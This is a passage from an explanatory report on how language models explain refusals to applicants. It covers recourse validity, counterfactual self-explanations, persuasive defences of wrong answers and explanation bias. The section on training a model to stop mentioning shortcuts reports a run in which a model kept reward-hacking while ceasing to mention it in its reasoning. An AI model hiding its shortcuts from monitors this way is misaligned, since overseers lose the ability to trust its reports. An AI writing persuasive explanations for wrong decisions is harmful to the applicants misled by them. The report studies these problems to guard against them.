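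The regulation has exceptions to the second obstacle, the restriction on owning a home. According to eCFR's *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets*, the government's online text, the restriction does not apply to a family that is offering the home for sale or can show that it is unsafe, too small, or too far from work. This family might only have had to put its house on the market, but the explanation gave it no reason to look into that.

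### Defining recourse validity

Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites, without changing what the person is asking for, would reverse the decision. Let x be the facts of the case and D the rules, so that D(x) = refuse. Let C be the facts the explanation cites, and G the facts that define the request, such as which student grant someone wants. The facts the person may change are then Δ, the members of C that are not in G:

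RV = 1 if D(y) = accept for some y that matches x on every fact outside Δ

RV = 0 otherwise

The family's explanation cites only its assets, so Δ = {assets}. The possible versions of y are the first two rows of the table, and both end in refusal, so RV = 0. If the explanation had also cited the home, all four rows would have been possible, including the last, and RV would have been 1.

A stricter version also holds fixed anything a person can't reasonably be told to change, such as citizenship.

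### Why the cited facts must touch every reason

A reason here is a set of facts that guarantees refusal whatever the other facts are, when no smaller part of the set would do so. The family's refusal has two reasons, {assets} and {home}. A reason can also contain several facts. For example, someone may be refused food assistance because they are enrolled in college at least half-time and don't qualify for a student exemption. Changing either fact removes that reason.

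An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when the facts in Δ include at least one from every reason. If they miss a reason, the person can change every cited fact and still be refused, because the facts in the missed reason stay the same and are enough to guarantee refusal. For example, the family could reduce its assets to nothing and still be refused because it owns the home.

If no change to the cited facts would reverse the refusal, the other facts must be enough to guarantee it. Removing any that aren't needed leaves a reason that contains none of the cited facts. So if the cited facts include at least one from every reason, some change to them must reverse the refusal. When the family's explanation cites both the assets and the home, the other facts are its income and clean record. These don't guarantee refusal, so some change to the assets, the home or both would reverse it.

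Arunkumar takes this result from earlier work on logic and diagnosis and uses it to predict when a true explanation will fail. Citing one reason is enough only if that reason shares a fact with each of the others. The family's two reasons share no facts, so citing either one alone must fail, however accurately the model describes it.

### Neither ground is necessary

When two grounds are each enough for a refusal, Pawar and colleagues' method gives both a necessity score of 0, because changing either one alone leaves the refusal in place. The family's income, which met the requirement and played no part in the refusal, also scores 0, so a tester who measured only necessity couldn't distinguish it from the assets and the home.

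Sufficiency does separate them, since each ground guarantees refusal by itself and scores 1. An explanation that cites only the assets therefore gets a perfect score, even though the other ground would still lead to refusal if only the assets changed. To find out what the family has to do, someone must change both facts together.

A counterfactual statement about one fact presents the same difficulty. It would be true to tell the family that lower assets would have made no difference, but the family might wrongly conclude that its assets were not a problem.

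### What 20 models told applicants

Arunkumar turned seven sets of real rules into programs that could compute every reason for a refusal. Two control access to documents and code repositories, two decide which software may run on a cluster of computers, and three determine eligibility for food assistance, public housing and federal student aid. In six of the seven, when a refusal had two or more reasons, citing only one did not show how to get the refusal reversed in at least 95% of cases, whichever reason was cited. The exception was the rules for code repositories, where the reasons shared a fact about the person's role.

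The test used 420 refusals, half of them with more than one reason. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations, usually from a prompt that included the rules and asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Another model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program computed whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. The results matched Arunkumar's hand labels on 95% of 200 explanations.

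When a refusal had several reasons, the five frontier models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, gave recourse in 92% to 99% of cases, meaning they told the applicant what changes would lead to approval. Among open models, whose parameters are public, the rate ranged from 44% to 97% for those with 27 to 32 billion parameters and from 23% to 70% for those with 8 to 21 billion. For public housing, the smaller open models cited a true reason 99% of the time but gave recourse 20% of the time.

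The more independent reasons there were, the worse every group did. The table shows the average share of explanations that were recourse-valid.

| Reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Four open models with reasoning on | Frontier models | Fewest facts to change, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
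| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

Reasoning before answering raised four open models' scores on refusals with several reasons from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%. But on refusals with four or more reasons, six of the nine reasoning and frontier models scored below 80%. Three frontier models were retested on these refusals with more reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% and GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 88%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 78%. These figures are approximate because there were only 34 such refusals.

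The last column is also relevant to the American guidance that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. Arunkumar points out that a notice that follows this advice could still omit a reason that guarantees another refusal.

### Checking the wrong thing

A company that reviews its explanations would probably check whether the reasons are correct. Arunkumar measured how often such checks rate an explanation that gives recourse above one that doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

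Checking whether an explanation cited a true reason scored 0.93 for the small models on refusals with a single reason, and 0.49 across all 20 models on refusals with several. This is expected from the argument about reasons, because citing one true reason is enough only when there are no others. For 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, the applicant would still have been refused whatever they changed about the facts cited.

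Language models made the same mistake when asked whether the explanations were correct. Three judges rated 84% to 89% of explanations as correct or nearly so, but their ratings scored only 0.56 to 0.62 at identifying recourse. The judges scored higher when asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts cited and nothing else. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, although Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. A company could therefore use a strong model to review its letters if it asks about the outcome, but it would still need some cases with known answers to check that the model is strong enough.

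### Asking for every rule

When the prompt included one extra sentence telling the model to name every rule that caused the refusal, all 14 open models that had been below 90% improved, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Frontier models had little room to improve and gained at most 5 points. The small models' explanations became longer, citing an average of 4.6 facts instead of 3.3, and for most of these models a larger share of the cited facts was irrelevant to the refusal.

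Telling the model to write for the applicant instead of the audit log helped less, and a test on three models suggests that most of the benefit came from removing the length limit. More surprisingly, asking those three models to state exactly what would have to change made almost no difference. A model has to identify all the obstacles before it can give good advice, and asking for advice doesn't make it do that.

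A deployer that has the rules as a program can use it to compute every reason for a refusal. When Arunkumar gave three small models a computed list of these reasons, an average of 95% of their explanations gave recourse. When Gemma-4-31B was given the request and the decision but not the rules, the share of its explanations that gave recourse fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% for public housing. A company that has a language model explain another system's refusals without telling it how that system decides risks leaving applicants without recourse.

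### Following the advice to the letter

Recourse validity is a lenient standard, because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the refusal, even if it never suggests that change. Arunkumar therefore extracted the specific changes that explanations proposed and reran the requests with exactly those changes.

Three small models received the prompt asking what would have to change. Most of their explanations proposed a specific change, but making that change worked only 17% to 21% of the time. Between 25% and 34% of the same explanations were recourse-valid. Thirteen models, including two from the frontier group, wrote directly to the applicant. Their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of cases, although 37% to 95% of their explanations were recourse-valid.

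Some applicants cannot change what led to their refusal. In the three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of the refusals with several reasons could not be reversed without changing something like citizenship. An honest letter would have to tell these applicants that reapplying won't help. Arunkumar did not test whether models write such letters. This warning matters as much as good advice, since without it a family could spend months fixing the one obstacle it can fix and still be refused.

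These percentages describe artificial cases. Arunkumar reduced each set of rules to a few facts with a few possible values and gave every combination equal weight, so the percentages don't show how many real applicants could be refused on several grounds. The housing program, for instance, doesn't model how money from selling a home might push a family back over the asset limit.

The study used six language models in place of applicants to choose which facts to change. Given one reason for the refusal, the models addressed every obstacle in at most 4% of trials; given all the reasons, they did so in 11% to 96%, depending on the model. People might notice a missing obstacle that a model overlooks, especially if they know the rules. Arunkumar also cites experiments by Sohini Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) in which people refused for a single reason did as well with a list of reasons as with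 counterfactual explanations. The case against listing only one reason is therefore strongest where several grounds for refusal apply at once, as they do in benefit rules.

### When the model itself decides

The housing authority has written rules, so a program can work out what would have to change for the family to be accepted. Pereira's company has only one rule, the cut-off of 60, and a language model produces the score, so nobody can look up what would raise it. The model can still write "With an income of $4,600 a month, the score would have been 61", and researchers have tested whether such statements are correct.

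In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) had seven open models answer a question, rewrite it so that their own answer would change to a given target, and then answer the rewritten question. In one example, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly worked out that a parcel weighed 16 pounds. Told to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it raised the first weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the model gave 26.

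Five of the seven models reached their target with 84% to 90% of their rewrites on invented decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan or provide medical treatment. The other two succeeded with 33% and 37%, and one of them often produced no rewrite. Results for predicting a person's income were far more erratic. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 67% of the time and a reasoning model 34%. No model exceeded 13% on mathematics problems.

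These figures come from a fresh conversation. When the model could still see its original answer and the request for a rewrite, the Llama model's success rate rose from 67% to 99% on income but fell from 90% to 77% on the invented decisions. A new application will normally be assessed in a fresh conversation, so if a company asks the model to confirm its advice in the original one, the model may say "yes" and then reject the applicant when they reapply.

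### Too much change or too little

Advice can also be correct but nearly useless because it lists more changes than the applicant needs to make. If Pereira read in a letter that the company would accept her with an income of $20,000 a month, ten years in her job and a complete address history, that would probably be true, but she wouldn't learn that completing her address history was enough.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured this problem with seven models, among them GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the reasoning model o3. The tasks were to predict income, house prices and heart disease from two to four facts. With so few facts, the researchers could run every possible combination and find the smallest change that would reverse each prediction. They then calculated how far a model's own suggestion overshot it:

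excess distance = (distance to the suggested case) − (distance to the nearest case with the opposite prediction)

When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the prediction, o3's suggestions always worked, but they went further than necessary by 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease, on a scale where 1 is the distance from one extreme of the dataset to the other. When asked how a house could be worth more than $1.5 million, o3 suggested the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

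When told to change as little as possible, the models suggested much smaller changes, but these often failed to reverse the prediction. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the models found the smallest change that worked 15% of the time, compared with 3% without the instruction.

The small suggestions would probably leave an applicant worse off. An applicant told to change far more than necessary may give up or do extra work, but if the suggested change is slightly too small, the applicant does the work and is refused again.

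Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the failures. Llama 3.3 70B's predictions were fairly stable, and 91% of its failed suggestions for income also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle either, since o3 always correctly identified which of several cases was closest to the original. None of 30 reasoning traces from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model contained an attempt to predict the model's own answer, and many described the prediction as if another model had made it. Telling the model to predict its own answer raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

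This is compatible with the later finding that explanations help readers predict a model's answers. A reader who learns that income matters can predict many cases correctly without knowing whether the threshold is $4,600 or $6,500, but Pereira would need to know the threshold.

### Do larger models do better?

Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, and no benefit from reasoning. But Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found a strong link with model size. They tested ten models from two families, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and pairs of sentences. The share of edits that reversed the model's own answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

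The studies tested different things. Changing "terrible" to "great" is an obvious way to reverse a review's verdict, while finding the income at which a prediction changes requires a precise estimate. Kalyvas and colleagues also could not identify the smallest change that would have worked. Their result is a good reason to expect improvement, but not to assume that a large model can state its own thresholds accurately. Neither study covers the best current models.

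In their experiment, when a model had to identify the key evidence before editing the text, its edits were smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked as important, but they reversed the model's answer less often. A company that added this step to improve its advice to applicants could therefore make the advice less reliable, and a reviewer who judged the advice by how sensible it looked would prefer the less reliable version.

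Reasoning helped in Arunkumar's study but not in the one by Mayne and colleagues, probably because the tasks differ. A model given the housing rules can check the application against each rule, whereas a model explaining its own score has no list of rules to check and must predict how it would respond to an application it hasn't seen.

### Influences the applicant never hears about

A language model may also respond to things that no list of grounds for refusal would include. In an example from *Biases in the Blind Spot*, a model rejected a casually worded application to borrow $73,937 for a holiday and approved a formal one with the same financial details. In a separate test, Gemma 3 12B approved loan applications in flawless English 3.5 percentage points more often than the same applications with errors, and the quality of the English came up in about 1% of its reasoning traces. Applicants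 could easily fix their wording, but wouldn't know to do so if the explanation left it out.

Other influences lie outside the application. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), models received three earlier cases along with each request. Changing only the recorded outcomes of those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised a DeepSeek model's approval rate by 39 percentage points, and the outcomes affected three of the other six models similarly. Telling the model to ignore them and decide from the written criteria reduced the effect from 39 points to 29. If a company's system retrieves past cases like this, an applicant could be refused because of how the company treated three other applicants, and would have nothing in the application to change.

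### Testing the advice before sending it

The property company can run altered applications and tell Pereira only about changes that worked, rather than rely on what the model writes about itself. With five factors and one alternative value for each, there are 2⁵ − 1, or 31, ways to change one or more of them. Testing each three times would take 93 runs, which is little work for a program. Changing several factors at once would also reveal cases like the family's, where no single change is enough.

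In the invented results for Pereira's application, completing the address history raised her score to at least 65 in all three runs. Whether this gives her recourse depends on why the history has a gap. If she stayed with a friend and left the address off the form, she can add it, but if she was travelling and had no address, she can't truthfully fill the gap.

Even tested advice can go out of date. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, notes that such advice assumes the model will be the same when the person applies again. This is risky for a company that rents a language model, because the provider may replace it within months. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) notes that such advice also treats each factor as if it mattered only to the decision. If the company told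 Pereira to stay longer in her job, she might turn down a better-paid one to improve her score. Before giving her that advice, the company would need to test it and be willing to honour it for as long as it takes her to follow it.

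## In what ways do post-hoc explanations mislead?

An explanation can mislead without anyone intending it. The property company could avoid sending Pereira bad advice by testing it, but even a well-meaning company may not think to do so. A model can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, explain the same decision more fully to one person than to another, garble the results of another explanation method, or learn in training to stop mentioning something it still does. Other harms depend on someone who gains from misleading the reader, such as an attacker who rewrites explanations or a lender that picks the one least likely to bring a complaint. Explanations can also mislead by omission, as when Pereira's letter left out the address gap and the family's letter left out the second obstacle.

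### A good case for a wrong answer

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) gave models a question and a wrong answer and asked them to defend the answer. They use the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look correct, and they treat this as an unintended pitfall, separate from deliberate misuse.

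In one example, the first sentence describes two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water. The second sentence, that two boys are throwing pebbles into a body of water, plainly follows from the first. GPT-4 had to defend the answer "neutral", meaning that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. Its defense was that the second sentence was accurate but left out details such as the boys' clothes. That is true but doesn't support "neutral", because a sentence can follow from another without repeating all of it.

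To measure the effect on people, Ajwani and colleagues took 500 common-sense questions and chose a wrong answer to each that was only slightly worse than the right one. Online raters scored how convincing the wrong answer was before and after they read a model's explanation of it, and how factually correct the explanation was. Each score was 1, 3 or 5.

| Model that wrote the explanation | Convincing before | Convincing after | Factual correctness |
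|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | 4.68 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | 3.86 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.74 | 3.84 | 4.04 |

All three increases are statistically significant, but only GPT-4's is large. The "before" scores differ by up to 0.78, even though the questions and wrong answers were the same. That difference is larger than the change any explanation produced, so the exact sizes of the effects are unreliable. The last column may matter more to someone who reviews explanations, because raters found few factual errors in GPT-4's, and a reviewer who checked them claim by claim would have had little to correct.

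Ajwani and colleagues then had GPT-4 Turbo look for ten persuasion strategies in the explanations. On the common-sense questions, 79% to 90% of each model's explanations emphasized the answer's advantages over the alternatives, and 67% to 79% used evidence selectively. On the sentence pairs, at least 92% reframed the question, as GPT-4 did with the pebbles. Appeals to authority were rare.

These percentages don't show how often models argue this way without being told to. Ajwani and colleagues prompted the models to convince an audience that the wrong answer was "definitely correct" and to explain why the others were wrong, so confident wording and comparisons with the alternatives were part of the task. They also didn't look for the strategies in explanations of right answers, though they expect them to appear there too. If the strategies do appear there, readers can't treat them as signs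 of a mistake.

Other prompts had a similar effect as long as they asked the model to convince the reader. A company could write such an instruction in good faith, wanting its letters to be clear and persuasive, but the model would follow it for wrong scores as well as right ones. Asking the model for the best case against its score would help expose a weak argument.

### When readers already know the answer

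In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue for and against both the right and the wrong answer to each of 100 common-sense questions. People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued for "bedroom" on the grounds that a bedroom is private, and against it on the grounds that many people share one. Each argument only draws attention to a circumstance that might apply, without adding any facts about this person.

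The table shows the average ratings. The gaps are simple subtractions that the paper doesn't report.

| Type of question | Argument shown | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 |
| Social situations | For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Social situations | Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| Social situations | Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |
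| General knowledge | None | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| General knowledge | For the answer | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| General knowledge | Against the answer | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| General knowledge | Both | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Every kind of argument made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations had the opposite effect in Palod and colleagues' study, probably because those participants usually couldn't solve the problems, whereas anyone can judge where a person might listen to the radio. People who already know the answer gain little from an argument and can be talked out of what they know. A leasing agent might be in that position if Pereira's last landlord had just told them that she always paid on time.

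Readers who saw an argument for a right answer rated that answer less plausible than readers who saw no argument. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers infer that it is merely plausible. But the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two sets of raters may account for some of the change. For the social questions, the overall shift in ratings after a supporting argument was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069).

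When seventeen language models rated the same answers, supporting arguments raised their ratings of wrong answers by between 0.8 and 1.0 points on average, about twice as much as they raised people's. A company that has a second model review its explanations could therefore have a reviewer that is easier to persuade than its staff. The company would avoid this by having the second model judge the application before it sees the explanation.

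### Unequal explanations of the same decision

Two applicants with identical files could both be rejected and receive very different letters, without either knowing about the other's. One might get a paragraph that lists four weaknesses, while the other gets a single sentence that gives her nothing to dispute.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) looked for such differences in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B. The models explained decisions in 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a name or other detail that signalled the person's gender, race, age, religion or a combination of these. The prompt stated the decision, so the models could vary only the explanation. Across the five models, the scenarios produced 400 pairs of explanations.

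Veldanda compared each pair on eight measures, including length, number of distinct reasons, emotional tone, hedging and reading level. For a measure m and a pair of explanations A and B:

disparity = |m(A) − m(B)|

effect size d = (average disparity) ÷ (standard deviation of the disparities)

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The study's effect sizes ranged from 0.46 for length to 0.86 for reading level, and all were highly statistically significant.

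These effect sizes can't show that the models favoured any group. A disparity is never below zero, so the average is positive whenever the two texts differ, and changing even one word of a prompt will often change the text. Suppose the differences were pure noise, followed a bell curve and favoured each group equally often. The average disparity would then be about 0.80 times the standard deviation of the noise, and the standard deviation of the disparities would be about 0.60 times it. The effect size would be 0.80 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.3, which is larger than any of the eight overall results. To separate bias from noise, a tester would also have to compare names from the same group, which the study didn't do.

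Signed differences are more informative because noise tends to cancel out. The table shows how much longer the explanations for the first group were and how many more reasons they contained. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Comparison | Pairs | Difference in words | Difference in reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* |
| Racial minorities and white people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 |
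| Older and younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 |
| Muslims and Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55* |
| Combined minority identities and comparison group | 35 | +3.5 | +0.23 |

Veldanda tested 25 signed differences and found four significant ones, when chance alone would produce about one. Women received longer explanations than men, and Muslims received fewer reasons than Christians. The result for Muslims would be worrying if confirmed, but it comes from only eight scenarios. The differences by race were small and not significant.

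Two explanations of the same decision differed in length by an average of 74 words for Qwen3 but only 13 for Llama. For some pairs, Qwen3 wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. Whatever the cause, an applicant who received so short an explanation would be poorly informed. The gap may be partly a technical fault. Veldanda limited replies to 512 tokens and removed any reasoning text before scoring, so if Qwen3's reasoning used up most of the limit, little would have remained for the explanation.

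Veldanda also told Qwen3 and GPT-OSS to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length or tone. A company that wants to know whether it treats applicants equally therefore has to test its letters, for example by running the same applications under several names from each group and checking whether one group's explanations are consistently shorter or vaguer.

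### Turning scores into sentences

An accurate feature attribution can still mislead applicants when a language model puts it into prose. Suppose an attribution method assigns −14 to Pereira's address gap, and the model writes, "Without the gap in your address history, you would have scored 62." That figure is her score of 48 plus 14, but an attribution is a share of the credit or blame for a score and need not equal the effect of removing the gap. When the company ran the application without the gap, she scored about 66. The model might also write that gaps "often indicate a previous eviction", which no attribution could support.

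Herrewijnen and colleagues take their warning about such distortions from Paulo Bruno Serafim and colleagues (2025). They add that a fluent but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none when the stakes are high. They give no figures for how often models distort the results they receive. Hong and Roth found that a plain template could be more useful than a fluent rewrite, which is indirect evidence that rewriting loses or blurs some of the information.

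This is probably the easiest of these problems to catch, because the company has the original numbers. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend using the prompt to restrict what the model writes, fixing the output's structure, and adding a step to check the text. A template would avoid the problem for a short list of factors, because it would present them without adding a theory about why they mattered.

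### Training a model to stop mentioning shortcuts

During training, a model can sometimes earn rewards meant for good results by taking a shortcut, such as writing code that passes a set of tests without solving the problem. If developers penalise shortcuts based on what the model writes about them, the model can reduce the penalty by writing about them less.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning traces as well. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

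Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The frequency of terms related to shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Anyone monitoring only the traces would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was growing. In a similar run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

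The result concerns reasoning traces, so it doesn't show that the same would happen with letters to applicants. But a company could create similar pressure without meaning to. Suppose it fine-tuned its model on feedback from reviewers who marked down any explanation that mentioned an applicant's previous district. The model might learn to stop using the district, or it might learn only to stop mentioning it. The explanations would look better in either case, so to find out which had happened, the company would have to change the district in a set of applications and see whether the scores changed, both before and after the training.

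### Explanations written to persuade

Some harms require bad intent. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studies an attacker who controls how an explanation is worded but does not change the model or its wrong answer. The attacker could be the deployer or an outsider with access to the software that passes the explanation to the reader.

Fan and colleagues showed 205 people an AI system's answers to questions in subjects such as medicine, business, law and mathematics. Each person saw 10 right answers with valid explanations and 30 wrong ones with explanations written to persuade. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7, then chose the main source of that trust, such as the explanation, their own knowledge or the AI system. The researchers compared average trust in right and wrong answers.

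People named the explanation as their main source for about 65% of the ratings. In those ratings, trust was nearly the same for wrong answers as for right ones (roughly 4.5 and 4.6). When people relied on their own knowledge, trust was clearly lower for wrong answers (4.5 against 5.8). The paper's summary that users trusted both kinds of explanation almost equally therefore applies only to the ratings based mainly on the explanation. Across all ratings, average trust was about 0.4 points lower for wrong answers.

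Even the result for the first group is less striking than it looks. Readers who spot an error will probably name their own knowledge as the reason for their rating. The ratings attributed to the explanation then come mostly from readers who noticed nothing wrong, and we would expect those readers to trust right and wrong answers similarly. The study also didn't test answers without explanations, so it can't show how much trust the explanations created. Before the experiment, the researchers discarded explanations that seemed untrustworthy, so the study tested a polished attack, and its results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary bad explanation.

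The study shows that prior knowledge protects people from being misled, but Pereira has little that would help. She knows her income and where she has lived, but nothing about how the model scores applications, so she is closer to the readers who relied on the explanation.

The reader also could not detect the attack from its tone, because the most persuasive explanations resembled ordinary expert writing. Flattery and emotional appeals were generally less persuasive. A company could guard against tampering by outsiders by keeping a copy of what the model wrote and comparing it with what the reader received. If the company itself had told the model to be persuasive, the two texts would match, so an investigator would need to see the instructions.

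### Choosing a convenient explanation

A company can mislead people without writing anything false by choosing among the many explanations that can fit one decision. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes explanations unsuitable where the two sides have opposing interests. When a company and a group of doctors develop a tool for detecting skin cancer, both want the most informative explanation. But a bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it benefits from one that leaves nothing to challenge.

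If the bank dealt with the same applicant repeatedly, it might still be truthful to protect its reputation. Bordt and colleagues point out that people come to trust an expert whose explanations keep proving right, which gives the expert a reason to stay accurate. But an applicant usually gets one explanation and can't test it, so the bank risks little by choosing a convenient one.

They argue that for a complicated model, there is generally no single true reason that would settle which explanation is correct. They applied four attribution methods to one prediction by a model that estimated a person's income from 12 inputs. One method gave a large role to the first input, while another rated the ninth as the most important. Each method measured something slightly different. For example, one measures how the output changes close to the person's actual data, and another compares the person with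 a reference group.

The choice of reference group alone can turn a strength into a weakness. For a model that simply adds up weighted inputs, the comparison method calculates:

contribution of income = weight × (applicant's income − average income of the reference group)

Suppose such a model adds one point for every $100 of monthly income (the figures here are invented). Compared with the average applicant, who earns $3,500, Pereira's $3,900 counts 4 points in her favour. If the company instead compares her with the applicants it accepted, who earn an average of $5,500, her income counts 16 points against her. Both calculations are correct. A company that wanted to draw attention away from her address history could use the second and tell her that income was a serious weakness.

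Bordt and colleagues wrote about conventional models that take a table of data. A company that uses a language model has even more explanations to choose from, since it can generate 20 for one score and send the one it likes best.

### Fairwashing

Before language models began writing explanations, researchers had shown that this kind of selection could make an unfair model look fair. In 2019 Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues introduced the term "fairwashing" for the practice. They searched for short lists of rules that reproduced most of a model's decisions but were considerably less unfair than the model. A company could publish such a list as a description of its system, and anyone who checked it against a sample of decisions would find that it usually matched, though the unfairness it left out would lie in the cases where it didn't. According to Fan and colleagues, later work by Himabindu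 Lakkaraju and a colleague showed that people can design explanations of conventional models to mislead experts.

A theorem in Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, helps to explain why a good overall match is weak evidence. Let ε be the difference in average error between an explanation and the true relationship it is meant to describe. Let δ be how much worse the explanation does within some group of cases. If a share λ of future cases comes from that group and the rest from the usual mix, then:

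additional error of the explanation ≥ λδ − ε

Suppose an explanation is 1 percentage point less accurate than the true relationship overall, but 30 points less accurate for applicants with irregular address histories. If half of next year's cases came from that group and the other half from the usual mix, the explanation's error would be at least 14 points higher (0.5 × 30 − 1). An auditor can look for both this weakness and fairwashing by checking how well the explanation matches the decisions for each group separately.

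### Sets of equally good explanations

Li calls a collection of explanations that perform about equally well a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. To show how such accounts arise, Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula:

score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilisation

Here, history is the length of the credit record, inquiries are requests to check it, delinquencies are missed payments, and utilisation is the share of available credit in use. Li trained five types of model, which all predicted the scores with low error, and calculated each factor's importance in each model.

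All five models ranked inquiries first and history second. The other two factors have almost equal true importance, at 24 for delinquencies and 25 for utilisation. Two models ranked delinquencies higher and three ranked utilisation higher. A lender that told applicants its three main reasons could therefore change the third by switching to an equally accurate model. It couldn't have hidden the most important factor, so its freedom to choose was quite limited in this simple example. Li expects more disagreement when the factors interact in complicated ways, as they would in a language model.

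Li sees these sets as an opportunity rather than a means of deception. In Li's system, one language model writes explanations, another makes predictions from them, and a third revises the instructions until the predictions stop improving. The system then combines the explanations. It outperformed the alternatives Li tested at predicting outcomes such as whether customers would leave a service. But Li defines a faithful explanation as one that captures the true relationships in the data. Such an explanation could still be wrong about why a particular model rejected a particular applicant.

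Requiring the company to disclose a set of explanations from different methods could protect applicants. If every reasonable method ranked the address gap first, Pereira could be fairly confident that it mattered. If the methods disagreed about her income, she would know that its place in the letter depended on which method the company chose.

### How much freedom does the company have?

Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations can't meet the law's aims when interests conflict. They think outsiders would usually learn more by testing the decisions directly, and that a society unwilling to give companies this much discretion should require models people can interpret without a separate explanation.

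Their argument is most convincing for attribution scores, which have no single correct value, and weaker for specific claims about what would have happened. There is a definite answer to whether Pereira would have passed with a complete address history, apart from some variation between runs, and the choice of method can't change it. A company that had to make such claims, and might have to prove them, would have much less freedom to invent reasons.

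Even a company that gave only true explanations could choose which ones to give. Suppose Pereira's application for a flat was rejected, but would have been accepted if she had either completed her list of addresses or earned $10,000 a month. The company could truthfully tell her about the income and leave out the addresses. She would probably conclude that she couldn't get the flat, although completing the list would have been enough. Rerunning her application with the higher income would only confirm what the company had told her. To discover what it had left out, someone other than the company would have to choose which changes to test.

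## Is an explanation enough to contest a decision?

Suppose Pereira challenges her rejection instead of applying again. Even if the company now tells her that the gap in her address history made the difference, it can reply that it considers such gaps a sign of risk and stands by its decision. To get the rejection overturned, she has to show that it was a mistake, and knowing the reason may not be enough.

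### Feeling informed and finding an error

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, asked 397 people to judge two loan applications that a conventional machine-learning model had refused. Each participant saw one of four amounts of information and rated, from 1 to 5, how adequate that information was and how trustworthy the system seemed.

| What participants saw | Adequacy of information | Trustworthiness | Wanted more information |
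|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| Also the factors used and the applicant's details | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| Also a ranking of the factors | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| Also three counterfactual explanations | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

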